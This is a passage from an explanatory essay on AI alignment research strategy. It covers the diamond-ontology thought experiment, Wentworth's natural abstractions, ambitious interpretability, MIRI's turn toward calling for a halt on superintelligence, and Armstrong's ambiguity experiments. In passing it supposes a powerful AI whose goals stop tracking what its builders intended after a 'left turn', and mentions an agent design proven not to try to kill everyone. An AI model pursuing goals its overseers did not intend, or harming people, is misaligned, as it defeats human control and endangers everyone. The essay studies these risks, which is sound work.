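The critics' main technical alternative is to work on the hard part directly. An old thought experiment, which Bensinger quotes from Soares's paper, illustrates one part of the problem. Programmers want an AI to make diamond, so they find the part of its world-model that represents atoms and define diamond as an arrangement of carbon atoms. The AI then discovers nuclear physics and adopts a more accurate model, which contains protons, neutrons and electrons instead of basic atoms. Nothing in the new model counts as carbon under the old definition, so the AI becomes indifferent between almost all outcomes, and its choices depend on the tiny chance that basic carbon atoms exist after all.

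Wentworth hopes to solve this with *natural abstractions*. He suspects that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so very different minds will arrive at many of the same ones and store them in a common format. If "tree" is useful because of how trees are rather than how human brains work, an AI with an unfamiliar design should have the concept too. People who understood the format could find the concept inside the AI, keep track of it as the AI's picture of the world changed, and perhaps make it the AI's goal.

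Soares says this plan addresses the real problem and would solve a big part of it if it succeeded. But he doesn't believe the key hypothesis in the form the plan requires. One of his readers raised a related doubt, that minds might share a concept but represent it in many equally natural ways, so people who understood the concept still wouldn't know what to look for inside a particular AI.

Theory and experiment could support each other in the programme Wentworth described in 2022. He wanted claims about how minds represent the world that researchers could check on many existing systems, together with theorems showing that the claims extend to new kinds of system. A weak-to-strong experiment tests existing systems but provides no theorem showing that its results extend to new ones. If Wentworth's programme succeeded, people would have a reason to trust a result for systems they had not tested,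 although the theorems would depend on assumptions that might not hold for a new system.

### More ambitious interpretability

Wentworth calls his project a much more ambitious version of interpretability. Soares thinks ordinary interpretability could also solve the problem if it succeeded so wildly that people could read the AI's concepts after a left turn and aim it at one they chose. He considers this very unlikely, but a bit more plausible than success through natural abstractions.

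He thinks most interpretability researchers have set themselves easier targets. They could make steady progress on those targets without ever reaching the level he has in mind. He still supports the work, though he expects the tools mainly to strengthen some other plan, and part of him fears that they will help companies make AI more capable well before they are good enough for alignment.

Soares's pessimism in 2022 came less from the difficulty of the problem than from how few people were working on it. He counted about three approaches supported by MIRI and one or two others that might help with the central difficulty, against at least nine that assumed it away or tried to avoid it. He would have felt much better about a hundred fairly independent approaches, even if he doubted each one. If each approach had a 2% chance of success, five independent ones would give about a 10% chance of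 at least one success, and a hundred would give 87%. The approaches would have to be based on different ideas, because a hundred variations on one mistaken idea would all fail.

### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI no longer expects research to succeed in time. Soares estimated in 2022 that, at the previous decade's rate, work like that of MIRI's theorists would take about a century to produce an understanding of minds sufficient for alignment. He had tried for a few years himself and failed. One MIRI employee says a large research effort there in 2020 and 2021 produced essentially nothing, but still considers it the right bet. MIRI's more recent output includes work by a technical governance group and a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares call for international coordination to prevent anyone from building superintelligence before alignment is solved.

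This is a considerable change from 2022, when Soares wrote that such coordination couldn't be achieved, though he encouraged people to prove him wrong. He also thought officials wouldn't be able to tell real solutions from bad ones, and that building a dangerous AI would get cheaper every year. Even if the political effort succeeded, people would still need a technical solution.

He has since told Bensinger that technical research and policy are both necessary. He suggested that the research aim for "uploads", which are working copies of human minds on computers. A halt to AI development would presumably give people time to create them. If the halt held, it would also prevent anyone from finding out whether the critics were right about superintelligence.

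Barnett has called it premature to shut down a whole field over largely informal arguments. In the same discussion, he put his own probability of doom this century, without a global pause, at less than 20%. He and MIRI disagree greatly about the odds, but a risk anywhere near 20% would be enormous by the standards of any other industry. Someone could therefore support a pause without being as confident as MIRI, but they would still have to judge its downsides and whether it would work.

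### Criticism without a rival method

Oversight researchers can fairly reply that the critics have no better method to offer a company with a model to release. Agent foundations has produced definitions, impossibility results and some guarantees, but apparently no procedure that developers now use to align large models. One of Soares's readers designed an agent that provably won't try to kill everyone if a certain parameter is high enough, and that eventually at least matches human intelligence. However, the proof assumes that the true description of the world is among those the agent considers, and nobody could run the agent in practice. The reader regarded these as ordinary computer-science problems, but they would have to be solved before the proof could lead to a usable system.

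Stuart Armstrong had worked for many years on how an AI's goals should carry over to new situations, but he changed his approach. He told Soares that philosophy and mathematics had run their course on the problem, at least for a while, and that further insight would come from experiments. His group trained an image classifier on faces with words written across them, where the word always matched the expression. They then gave the classifier unlabelled images where the two didn't match, such as a smiling face with the word "SAD". A good algorithm should detect that either feature could explain the training labels and keep both possibilities open.

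Soares thought this was worth doing but of little use for the hard part, because an AI that asks about ambiguous cases helps only if people can already get it to pursue what they ask for. This is the critics' usual objection, that the experiment assumes a cooperative system, and Armstrong had no way to show that it would extend further. But Armstrong had something he could test and improve, and neither of them had learned from decades of theory how to aim a powerful AI at anything.

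The critics could be right even though they have no alternative. An engineer can show that a bridge will collapse without knowing how to build a better one, and the town can then decide not to open it. MIRI wants governments to make that kind of decision about superintelligence. Until governments do, companies will continue to release models, and the critics have given those companies reasons to distrust their safety tests without offering better ones.
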